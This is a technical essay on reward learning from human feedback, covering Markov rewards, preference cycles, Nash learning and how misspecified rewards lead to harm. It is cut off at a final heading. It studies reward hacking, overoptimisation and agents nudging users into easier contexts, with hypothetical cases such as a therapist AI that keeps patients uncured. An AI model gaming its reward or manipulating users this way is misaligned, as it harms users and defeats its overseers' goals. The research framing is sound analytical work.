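In the usual training method, people compare two responses to the same prompt x, and the learner fits a score r(x, y) for each response y with the Bradley-Terry formula. Reinforcement learning then pays this score only at the last token. Every token also carries a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) gives the reward for token aₜ in state sₜ as

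−β log [π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)], plus r(x, y) if the response ends there,

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Without the penalty, every token earns 0 except the last, whose reward depends on all the text before it. This reward is history-based, but it is also Markov because the state at that point includes all the earlier text. For example, if a model writes a treatment plan, the line "take a dose in the evening" can earn 1 or −11, depending on what the plan gives for the morning.

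A score that can depend on the whole text in any way is harder to identify from data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about utility functions over long sequences. Such functions can express the value of keeping a promise, which a reward on a simple state can't. But if someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, the purchases fit both a sensible utility function and an absurd one that gives 1 only to that sequence.

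### Rewards for outcomes and rewards for steps

A single score at the end of a response doesn't show which of its several hundred tokens made it good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contrasts this with robotics and games, where the learner usually assumes a trajectory's score is the sum of its step rewards and can divide that score among the steps in any way that fits the data.

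Rafailov and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation (DPO) also produces a reward for each token. DPO skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on comparisons. For the optimal policy π*, the reward it implies for a token is

β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s),

where V* is the best achievable value from a state, with the penalty included. This is the token's reward r plus potential shaping, so it ranks responses to a given prompt in the same order as r.

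However, comparisons of whole responses can't determine how to divide a response's score among its tokens. A response worth 3 could earn all of it on the last token or 1 on each of three tokens, and every comparison would come out the same. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) notes that the best token-level policy is hard to reach in practice because the data contain only labels for whole responses.

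People or programs can instead score the steps of a solution directly. The way the step scores are combined determines what this method assumes about value. Suppose one solution to a maths problem gets nine of its ten steps right but ends with the wrong answer, while another has four correct steps and ends with the right answer. At the start, each has an estimated 40% chance of success.

| Rule | Ten steps, wrong answer | Four steps, right answer | Assumption about value |
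|---|---|---|---|
| Score the final answer | 0 | 1 | Only the result counts |
| Add 1 for each correct step | 9 | 4 | Each step adds value regardless of the others |
| Take the lowest step score | 0 | 1 | A solution is as good as its worst step |
| Add up each step's change in the chance of success | −0.4 | 0.6 | Only the result counts, and steps share the credit |

Adding 1 for each correct step makes the same assumption that failed for the two doses, even though the scoring model has access to the whole text. The last rule avoids this. It is Bowling and colleagues' general construction, with the chance of success in place of the utility of the history. The two totals differ by 1, just as the final-answer scores do, but the learner gets a signal at every step.

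### Conversations with several turns

In a conversation, the transcript also includes the user's replies. *InterMT* (2025), a project on conversations that mix text and images, distinguishes two ways to collect preferences. Judges can choose the better next reply in an unfinished conversation, or compare complete conversations that began with the same question.

If judges only compare replies, it isn't safe to add up the resulting scores over a conversation. Both replies in a comparison follow the same earlier conversation h, so adding any number c(h) to the scores of all replies to h leaves every comparison unchanged. The best reply in a single turn also stays the same, but over several turns the agent's replies affect which h comes next, so these arbitrary numbers affect its choices.

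Suppose a user makes a vague request, and judges rate a clarifying question 1 point above a guess. In the next turn, all replies might score 3 points lower after a question than after a guess, because judges never compared replies across the two situations. An agent that maximises the total score will then guess. Comparing complete conversations would correct this, but each judgement would then cover many turns and give less information about any one of them.

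A reward with the right values in every situation can still give an agent a bad incentive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a reward that depends on the current context, such as the user's instruction, and an agent that adds up these rewards across contexts. The agent gains by entering contexts with higher rewards, for instance by persuading the user to ask for something easier.

*A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes several algorithms for multi-turn training that learn from a score for the complete conversation. REFUEL generates two continuations of the same conversation and uses the difference between their final scores to estimate how much better one reply was than the other. ArCHer learns the value of whole messages and uses it to train the choice of tokens within each message. These methods help assign credit to individual turns,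 but they don't change what the conversation's score can express.

### Agents that lose part of their context

An agent that works on a task for hours can produce more text than its context can hold. Its software may then drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary. If it does, the agent's visible state no longer contains the full history, so the objection at the start of this section does not apply.

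Suppose one user in ten begins by telling the agent never to email clients directly, and the summary later leaves this out. An email is worth 1 if the user gave no such instruction and −5 if she did. The two cases look the same in the shortened context, and sending the email earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average, so an agent trained to maximise reward will send it.

Correct rewards don't prevent this, even if the reward model sees the full log, just as they didn't help the dispenser that couldn't see the morning dose. If the agent writes its own summaries, training it with rewards based on the full log can fix the problem, because those rewards favor summaries that keep the instruction. This doesn't work if the reward model also sees only the shortened text, because it then gives both emails the same score.

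Some relevant facts never enter the transcript. In the example from Lang and colleagues, the hidden installation error would be missing however long the transcript was.

### Goals that no score per transcript can hold

Now suppose that every transcript is complete and every score is accurate. Some goals still concern many conversations together.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for a quiet beach on the same morning. Two beaches are nearby, and each stays quiet with up to 500 visitors, so the chatbot should send half the people to each. The transcripts differ only in the name of the beach, so a reward that reads the whole transcript gives one score for each beach. As with the clinic that wanted an even split between two drugs, no pair of scores makes the even split the only best policy.

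The penalty for leaving the reference model does preserve some variety. The policy that maximises the average score minus the penalty is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β).

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, so the fitted scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, and the reference model gives both answers equally often. The trained model then gives A 60% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1. The remaining variety depends on β and the reference model, neither of which represents how much variety people want. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on "preference collapse", in which training without a penalty for departing from the reference model concentrates on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward model captures people's preferences.

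Replacing a limit on an error rate with a fixed penalty per mistake causes a different difficulty, because it can change the best policy. Suppose a health chatbot can answer a question, worth 1, or refer the user to a doctor, worth 0. The operator allows dangerous mistakes in at most 1% of conversations. If every answer has a 2% risk of a dangerous mistake, the best policy is to answer half the questions and refer the rest. If the score instead subtracts λ for each mistake, an answer is worth 1 − 0.02λ on average. The best policy is then to answer every question if λ is below 50 and none if it is above 50.

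If the risk varies between questions, a penalty for mistakes can work. With risks spread evenly from 0 to 4%, a penalty of about 35.4 makes the chatbot answer the 71% of questions with a risk below 2.8%, and mistakes occur in 1% of conversations. But this penalty suits only that mix of questions. If users later ask only questions with risks between 2% and 3%, the chatbot answers 83% of them and the rate of mistakes doubles to 2%. Each transcript is still scored the same way, and no individual score shows that the mistake rate now exceeds the limit.

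Effects can also build up slowly. A student may prefer a full solution to a hint every evening and learn less over the term as a result, but the exam that would show this isn't in any transcript. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through interacting with AI systems. If so, measuring only whether a system satisfies preferences can't distinguish one that respects its users from one that wins approval by changing what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that the deployed model keeps optimising for the preferences people had when the data were collected, even as its users change.

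In principle, state augmentation could help with all these goals by letting the chatbot see how many people it has sent to each beach, how many mistakes it has made this month, or how the student did in earlier lessons. The whole deployment would then be one long trajectory with its own score. But a judge would have to compare entire deployments, and there are far fewer deployments than conversations.

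### Preferences that run in a circle

A reward model also assumes that preferences are transitive. Suppose three judges rank responses A, B and C from best to worst as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split for each pair, but the actual split is two to one.

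Liu and colleagues prove that a reward model can represent the majority preferences among a set of responses if and only if they contain no such cycle. They also prove that, with at least three judges, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This sounds like strong evidence against reward models, but it depends on how they model the judges. Each response has a positive weight w, and a judge fills the places in a ranking from the top down, choosing among the remaining responses with probability proportional to their weights. The chance that a judge ranks A above B is then

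w_A / (w_A + w_B),

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with log w as the reward. A reward model therefore fits the population of judges exactly. The cycles arise because a fixed number of judges votes on a growing number of responses, so some close votes go against the weights. With a fixed set of responses that have different weights, the cycles would disappear as more judges voted. The theorem shows that cycles are likely in small panels, not that people in general have cyclic preferences.

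Language models that act as judges sometimes violate transitivity. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, none of which is a current model. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found a rate of 10.8% for a small Llama-3 model. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, or in half of those where two choices imply the third. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo generally violated transitivity more when the systems it compared were closer in quality. Ordinary noise would have the same effect, since it is most likely to change a judgment when two options are nearly equal.

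Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose another explanation in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They treat a language model's choices as a mixture of several consistent rankings, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores, and find that the combined preferences often hide distinct groups. A single average score could therefore misrepresent all of them.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify such groups among judges and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. For example, suppose half the judges in one population rank A above B above C and the other half rank them in reverse, while in a second population every ranking is equally common. If each judge compares only one pair, both populations split evenly on every pair. Rankings of all three responses would distinguish the populations,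 because nobody in the first one puts B at the top.

### Learning from comparisons without a score

Some methods accept cycles and learn the preferences themselves. A general preference model gives a probability P(y ≻ y′ | x) for each pair of responses, with the only condition that the probabilities for the two orders add up to 1. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced a way to train a language model on such preferences. Two policies compete, and each tries to produce responses that beat the other's. The win rate of π against π′ is

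P(π ≻ π′) = the average of P(y ≻ y′ | x), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′.

The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. In this game, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. For the cycle above, the equilibrium policy outputs A, B and C with equal probability.

Against a fixed opponent, the win rate is an average of scores, where each response's score is its chance of beating that opponent. The equilibrium maximises the lowest win rate over all opponents. It therefore has the form of the worst-case rule for several objectives, which a single reward can represent only in special cases.

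Nash learning only sometimes produces varied responses. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a penalty, the equilibrium mixes responses exactly when no response beats every other by a majority, and that it then mixes at least three. If there are only two answers and 60% of people prefer A, the equilibrium always gives A. Nash learning doesn't solve the beach problem either, because a judge who sees one conversation at a time has no reason to prefer one beach to the other.

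Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) approximates the equilibrium in rounds. The current policy πₜ writes several responses to each prompt, and the preference model estimates how often each response beats the others. Training then moves the policy towards

πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ | x)),

where η is the step size. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, and the policy currently gives A half the time and the others a quarter each. If a response ties with itself, the win rates are 0.5 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.625 for C. The next policy gives C more often, because C beats the most common response. Once C is common, B gains in turn.

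Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove convergence for a variant of this method, but only for the average of the policies from all rounds. The guarantee doesn't cover the final policy, which a company would normally deploy. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, propose a different algorithm for finding the equilibrium and report higher win rates than earlier methods after the same number of passes through the training data.

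The preference model itself needs a compact form. The best-known design represents each response by a vector v and computes

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = logistic(vᵀ W v′),

where W is a matrix that makes the result change sign when the responses swap places. In two dimensions, with vectors of length 1, the expression in brackets can be the sine of the angle from v to v′. Three responses placed 120 degrees apart then form a cycle, in which each beats the next about 70% of the time.

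Huang and colleagues show that this design has trouble with a fourth response that beats all three. In two dimensions, each of the three would have to lie less than half a turn ahead of the fourth, and responses that all fit within half a turn can't form a cycle. More dimensions help, but for any fixed number some cycle leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score r:

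P(y ≻ y′ | x) = logistic(r(y) − r(y′) + vᵀ W v′).

The table gives their results on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can pick out good responses. The last two rows show results for the better of two vector sizes.

| Preference model | Accuracy with Gemma-2B | Accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| Vectors only | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Hybrid | 57.63% | 70.95% |

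These gains are small. In one Llama version, removing a constraint that the theory requires raised accuracy by 0.58 points, not much less than the hybrid's whole advantage of 0.85. The benchmark also has intended right answers, so it doesn't test whether the hybrid better represents cycles in human preferences. Huang and colleagues did test the hybrid on artificial data with cycles they had built in, and it learned them faster and more accurately than the vectors alone.

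The differences were larger after policy training. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the hybrid with a modified form of SPPO reached a win rate of 46.8%, against 40.9% for Bradley-Terry scores with standard SPPO. The modified form relies on the ordinary score at first and gradually adds the cyclic part. The comparison therefore changes both the preference model and the training method, and doesn't show how much of the gain comes from representing cycles. GPT models judged the responses, and Huang and colleagues checked the models' agreement with people.

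### Whether preferences are the right target

A more basic criticism applies to both scores and general preference models. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most of the papers rely on preferences instead of defining values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this approach "preferentist" and argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a record of someone's past choices doesn't show how they would choose in a new situation.

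Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a place for reward learning. In a narrow task such as buying groceries or checking maths homework, people can usually say how much quality is worth in money, and one number may be enough. But a rater who judges how well a response follows instructions is judging it as a response of a certain kind, not saying how good it is for the user's life. A score fitted to her answers therefore shouldn't guide an assistant in every part of that life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align AI systems with standards that the people affected negotiate for each social role, such as that of a good assistant.

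This would change what judges assess and who sets the standard, but it might not change the mathematics. If judges apply the standard to one transcript at a time, a learner can still fit a single score to their answers, and that score won't account for the error rate or the crowded beach.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest removing the incentive to manipulate contexts by using agents that have preferences within each sequence of contexts but none between sequences. Such an agent may still gain from influencing the user if it can plan ahead. Suppose a user stays with a writing task half the time and switches to coding otherwise, and one writing task in ten would go badly. By default, 45% of sessions are good writing, 5% are bad writing and 50% are coding. If the agent nudges the user towards coding when the writing would go badly, and towards writing slightly more often otherwise, it can change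 this to 50% good writing and 50% coding. Writing sessions improve and coding is as common as before, so an agent that compares whole plans could prefer the manipulation without preferring either context.

*Position* (2026) also rejects preferentism but objects to the proposed remedy. It argues that coherent and locally legitimate preferences often harm society, and that a negotiation among people with unacceptable values could endorse those values. It instead proposes minimum requirements that no preference can override. A reward model could enforce such a requirement on individual responses with a large enough penalty. But if the requirement limits harm across a society, judging each transcript separately won't show whether the system meets it.

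## From a wrong goal model to dangerous behaviour

A learned reward that misrepresents a goal does no harm until someone trains an agent on it. The argument that the Markov assumption leads to dangerous behaviour has five premises:

1. People's goals include parts that no Markov reward can express.
2. Reward learning fits a Markov reward anyway.
3. The fitted reward is most wrong about behaviour that the data rarely cover.
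4. Optimisation moves the policy towards that behaviour.
5. Some of the resulting harm is severe or irreversible.

The expressivity theorems show that some goals have no Markov reward, and Skalse and Abate found that this holds for almost all the goals they studied about risk, multiple objectives and what remains possible. But the theorems use a strict standard, requiring the reward to match the goal's complete ordering of policies, and they don't measure how much the inexpressible parts matter to people. Researchers commonly fit a Markov reward anyway for robots and games, but less so for chat models, whose reward models take the whole transcript as input. The goals that remain inexpressible for chat models mostly span many conversations or can't be written as an average of scores.

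### Low training error does not guarantee low regret

A reward model can fit its training data well and still produce a bad policy. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this can happen because the model learns from a reference policy's data, but its accuracy matters most on the behaviour that the optimised policy favours.

Let e be the learned return of a trajectory minus its true return. The average of e over a policy's trajectories is the amount by which the learned reward overrates that policy. Suppose training makes the average of e² over the data small. A standard inequality, Cauchy-Schwarz, connects the two:

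|average of e under the policy| ≤ √(average of e² in the data) × √(average of w² in the data).

Here w is a trajectory's frequency under the policy divided by its frequency in the data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a bound for language models with the same two parts: the reward model's error on its training distribution, and a coefficient that amplifies this error and grows as the policy moves away from that distribution.

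Suppose one day in 10,000 in the data has two doses. The learned reward is 2 on that day instead of −10, and is correct on all other days. The average squared error is 144/10,000 = 0.0144, and its square root is 0.12. For a policy that always gives both doses, w is 10,000 on two-dose days and 0 on all others, so the second factor is 100. The bound is 12, which is exactly how much the learned reward overrates this policy. Since the policy has the highest learned return, an agent trained to the optimum will follow it, with a regret of 11.

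This also proves the general point, because for any training error tolerance above zero, double doses can be rare enough in the data that the learned reward meets it while its best policy still has a regret of 11.

A guarantee is possible if the data cover every possible day. If each day makes up at least 1% of the data, an average squared error of 0.0001 limits the error on any day to 0.1, and the regret to 0.2. But the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so in a long task most of them must be very rare in the data.

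The Markov assumption makes this problem harder to notice. If a goal is Markov, the data only have to cover the individual steps, because the learner can correctly add up their rewards in new combinations. Suppose half the days in the data have only a morning dose and half have only an evening dose. A policy that gives both doses every day takes each step only twice as often as it occurs in the data, so it looks close to the data if we only count steps, even though no day in the data has both doses. Counting steps would be the right check for a Markov goal, but here it misses the only harmful combination.

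When a learner minimises average loss, its errors tend to concentrate on rare behaviour, because mistakes about rare cases add little to the average. But errors are not always confined to rare behaviour. When judges compared all the patient's days equally often, the fitted reward undervalued the single doses too.

### Why almost every inexact reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a proxy, meaning an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, could make behaviour worse. With J₁ for the proxy's expected return and J₂ for the true one, the pair of rewards is hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

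J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such policies exist, the pair of reward functions is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it rewards cleaning the attic more than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the true values are 1 and 2. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan.

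The second proxy also becomes hackable once policies can be random. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has a higher proxy return of ½ but a lower true return, also ½. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this: over all stationary policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives all policies the same return.

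The reason is again that expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. From a policy that gives every action some probability, one can move a little in any direction in which policies differ. Let u₁ and u₂ be the directions, with length 1, in which J₁ and J₂ rise fastest. If they differ, then moving in the direction u₁ − u₂ raises J₁ and lowers J₂, because

u₁ · (u₁ − u₂) = 1 − u₁ · u₂ > 0 and u₂ · (u₁ − u₂) = u₁ · u₂ − 1 < 0.

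The argument requires only a small solid region of policies, so it still applies when restricted to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies. It fails for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two policies in such a list behave differently, then for every reward there is another that ranks the policies differently and doesn't value them all equally, yet forms an unhackable pair with the first.

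The theorem assumes two Markov rewards, but it also covers the two-dose goal, because the goal and any proxy are both Markov once the state includes the full history. No Markov reward on the original states ranks policies the way the goal does, so every such reward is hackable unless it values all policies equally.

This is weaker support for the argument for danger than it seems, because the theorem applies equally to a proxy whose reward for one step is off by a thousandth. It can't show that the Markov assumption causes worse errors than anything else does. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice. A policy with a low proxy return and a high true return makes the pair of proxy and true rewards hackable, but training may never come near that policy. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate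 change along the way.

### Goodhart's law as geometry

To predict harm, we need to know which policies training passes through. Goodhart's law says, informally, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, this implies that optimising a proxy first raises the true return and then lowers it. Karwowski and colleagues explain this pattern by following the policy through the polytope of occupancy measures.

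Suppose a patient does a morning exercise with probability p and an evening exercise with probability q. The morning exercise is truly worth 3 and the evening one −1, but the learned reward gives them 2 and 1. As vectors, the two rewards are 45 degrees apart. Training starts from random behaviour and always moves in the direction that increases the learned return fastest.

| Stage of training | p | q | Learned return | True return |
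|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Edge of the square | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| Corner | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

At first, both probabilities rise, and the gain from the morning exercise outweighs the loss from the evening one. At the edge, p can't rise any further, so training can raise the learned return only by adding evening exercise, which lowers the true return. In larger environments, the path may change direction at many boundaries, and the true return may start to fall at each change. This is less likely when the two rewards point in similar directions.

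The researchers tested how often this happens in grids, tree-shaped environments and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random rewards, used one as the true reward and blended in the other to create proxies at increasing distances from it. The true return rose at first and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 results. That share depends on how they chose the rewards and environments, so it isn't an estimate for real applications.

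They also derive a rule for stopping training before the true return falls. If the true reward is known to lie within an angle θ of the learned one, training should stop once the learned return rises, per unit of distance, at less than sin θ times its maximum rate. In the exercise example, the rate along the edge is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 of the maximum, which is below sin 45° ≈ 0.71, so training stops at the edge with a true return of 2.25. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true return. But it also stops training when the true return would have kept rising, and on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

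### When the true goal is curved

Both the explanation and the stopping rule assume that the true goal is Markov, which makes the true return linear over the polytope. Along a straight path, the true return therefore rises throughout, falls throughout or stays level, so if it rises and then falls, the fall must begin at a boundary.

If doses occur independently with probabilities p and q, the expected value of the two-dose goal is p + q − 12pq, which is a curved surface over p and q. A learned reward of 1 per dose perfectly fits data without double doses. Training on that reward, starting from a policy that never gives a dose, raises p and q together.

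| Probability of each dose | Learned return | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/12 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 1/6 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 2 | −10 |

The true value starts to fall at a probability of one twelfth, well before the path ends, but the stopping rule doesn't stop training there. The learned return rises at its fastest possible rate up to the last corner, so for any θ below 90 degrees the rule lets training continue until the true value is −10. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the true goal is a Markov reward within the angle θ. No such reward exists here, and estimating θ from single-dose data would give an angle of zero.

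The calculation shows that the Markov assumption itself can invalidate a safety guarantee without any sign of trouble in the data. It can't establish how often real goals curve this sharply.

### Mistaking means for ends

A wrong reward can also do great damage when the true goal is Markov. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables for themselves, which makes them a terminal goal, or may dislike them and eat them as a means to health, which makes them an instrumental goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a small confusion between the two kinds of goal can lead to the worst possible policy.

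Their example has three states:

- the common state, which earns 0 and which an agent leaves with probability ε each time it tries;
- the instrumental goal, which comes next and costs 1 per step, and where the agent can stay or move on;
- the terminal goal, which earns M and returns the agent to the common state.

Let ε be 1/15 and M be 20. An agent that always moves on takes 17 steps per cycle on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19 per cycle, or about 1.12 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the lowest average of any policy.

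Suppose the learned reward gives the instrumental goal 1.5 instead of −1 and is otherwise correct. Moving on earns 21.5 per cycle, or about 1.26 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 1.5 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay there forever.

Reward learning can produce this error if people judge a clip partly by the prospects it ends with. In the model that Marklund and colleagues use, the rater adds the optimal value of the last state to the clip's rewards, but the learner assumes that she counts only the rewards. They prove that with unlimited comparisons between single transitions, enough to link all the states, the learned reward of each state equals its value plus a constant. The instrumental goal is only one step from the terminal goal, so its value is almost as high, at about 16.8 above that of the common state compared with 18.9 for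 the terminal goal. A reward that is 13% value and 87% true reward is enough to make staying the best policy, and the share of value needed shrinks as M grows and ε falls.

A perfectly learned advantage preserves the best policy when used as the reward, because it never rewards waiting. If a state's value is used as the reward instead, an agent can collect it again on every step it stays in that state.

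An environment is vulnerable when high-reward states are hard to revisit and some state with a high value but a low reward is easy to stay in. The video game Montezuma's Revenge has both features. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play it using a learned reward. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose learned reward favours getting patients to resist a compulsion briefly. The therapist keeps repeating this exercise and never cures them, because a cured patient provides no more reward.

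The theorem on slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of confusion is probably too restrictive for real cases. The mistake is also entirely in the model of feedback. A Markov reward expresses the goal exactly, so the example is evidence that wrong rewards can be dangerous, but not that the Markov assumption is dangerous.

### Experiments with more optimisation and larger models

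In the best-known experiments, Pan and colleagues (2022) wrote flawed rewards by hand for several environments. Skalse and colleagues report that optimising these rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones, according to Canale's (2026) review of such trends, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*.

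Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied language models, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure the true reward exactly. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences and optimised the language models against the proxies. The gold reward first rose in proportion to √K and then fell. Here K is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Karwowski and colleagues note that the effect was weaker with larger reward models and more training data.

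Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated this design with current models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* to test how much the results depend on the amount of data. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each of 128 new prompts, they had 8,192 responses and picked the one that the proxy scored highest among N of them, for values of N up to 8,192.

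Their theory limits the gain in true reward to

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, M is now the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, then, more optimisation can't help unless there is more data, and data help slowly. If the gain grows as √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases it by only about 40%. The measured peaks fit this form well. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels it explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a gain proportional to M, though log M did almost as well, at 99.0%. These results concern the highest true reward reached, so they confirm that optimisation has a useful limit but don't measure how much harm lies beyond it.

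Evidence on whether larger models make the problem worse is mixed. Canale contrasts the results of Pan and colleagues with others that point the other way. In those, larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores, and a language model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. Policy size mattered little in a comparison of two sizes. Most such comparisons cover two to five sizes within one model family. Canale's new measurements concern other risks, such as sycophancy and hidden backdoors.

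None of these experiments isolates the Markov assumption. Karwowski and colleagues used Markov rewards for both the true goal and the proxy. In the language-model experiments, the gold model and the proxies each score a whole response, so the proxies fail for other reasons, such as limited data. The results therefore support the claim that a wrong reward can lead to worse behaviour, but they don't show that any case of reward hacking was caused by a goal that needed memory.

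The forum post *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* makes a more direct argument about a farsighted agent that sees only part of the world and gets a reward based on each observation. The same camera image can come from a good situation or a bad one, so there may be no reward on single images whose best policies do what people want. A commenter gives the example of rewarding a robot for seeing blue so that it will collect blue blocks, which may work until the robot has access to blue paint.

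The post exempts methods in which people grade trajectories, including Christiano and colleagues' method. This exemption is too broad, because that method's learned reward still scores only a few observations at a time. The post offers a thought experiment but no measurements.

### How severe the harm could be

An agent that gets stuck on a ladder in a video game does no harm, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and can typically be fixed by changing the objective. But they argue that, under the conditions they set out, a sufficiently advanced agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. This is because only a competent agent can find the rare outcomes that score well but are terrible.

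In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet rigorously established that slight errors in a reward could be catastrophic. The 2026 result gives a proof under stated conditions, but it is unclear how closely real environments resemble those conditions. The result also covers any objective that current development methods produce, whether or not it is Markov. If the result is right, a richer goal model would remove one source of error but would not remove the danger.

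Irreversible harm is more closely connected to the Markov assumption. Although a Markov reward can penalise a permanent loss that someone thought to list, it can't penalise the loss of options in general in an unfamiliar environment. The side-effect measures described earlier try to penalise this general loss.

### Whether other errors matter more

A sceptic could accept every premise and still think the Markov assumption is a minor problem. In the cases above, rewards failed because of hand-written shortcuts, limited data or a wrong model of how people give feedback, so a team with limited time may do better to fix those first.

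A wrong goal model is a different problem from a shortage of data. In a proof, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that assigns each response its expected true reward, given the comparisons. For any policy based on the same information, the expected proxy reward equals the expected true reward, so optimising this proxy harder can't lower the true reward on average, however few comparisons there are. But this holds only if the learner's assumptions allow for the true reward. If the true reward isn't Markov, a learner that considers only Markov rewards will average over the wrong possibilities, and more data won't correct that.

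In practice, reward models don't calculate such averages exactly, so limited data is also a danger for them. The sceptic's reply is strongest for chat models, which already read the history within a conversation, and weaker for an agent that scores each step separately in a task where combinations of steps matter.

### Whether limiting optimisation contains the harm

If too much optimisation causes the harm, one remedy is to optimise less. Both the stopping rule and the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy do this. Marklund and colleagues find that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting K grow in proportion to log(pM), so that the policy moves no further than the data can support.

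The right strength for the penalty is hard to find. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the two doses on 5% of occasions, independently, which has a true value of 0.07. The learned reward is again 1 per dose, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 1.83, training raises each probability to one twelfth and the true value to 0.083, the highest that adjusting β can achieve. With β below 0.75 the true value is negative, and at 0.1 it is about −10. The penalty can prevent harm, but even the best β achieves little of the possible value of 1. The learned return rises steadily as β falls, so it doesn't show where to stop lowering β.

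A limit on K also protects less well against rare disasters. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, another policy can raise that chance to 50% with a divergence of only 6.2 nats. For comparison, picking the best of 8,192 responses has a nominal divergence of about 8.0 nats, although that method could raise the chance to at most 0.8%. A limit on average divergence therefore cannot replace a separate limit on catastrophic actions.

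### Whether people can correct the reward in time

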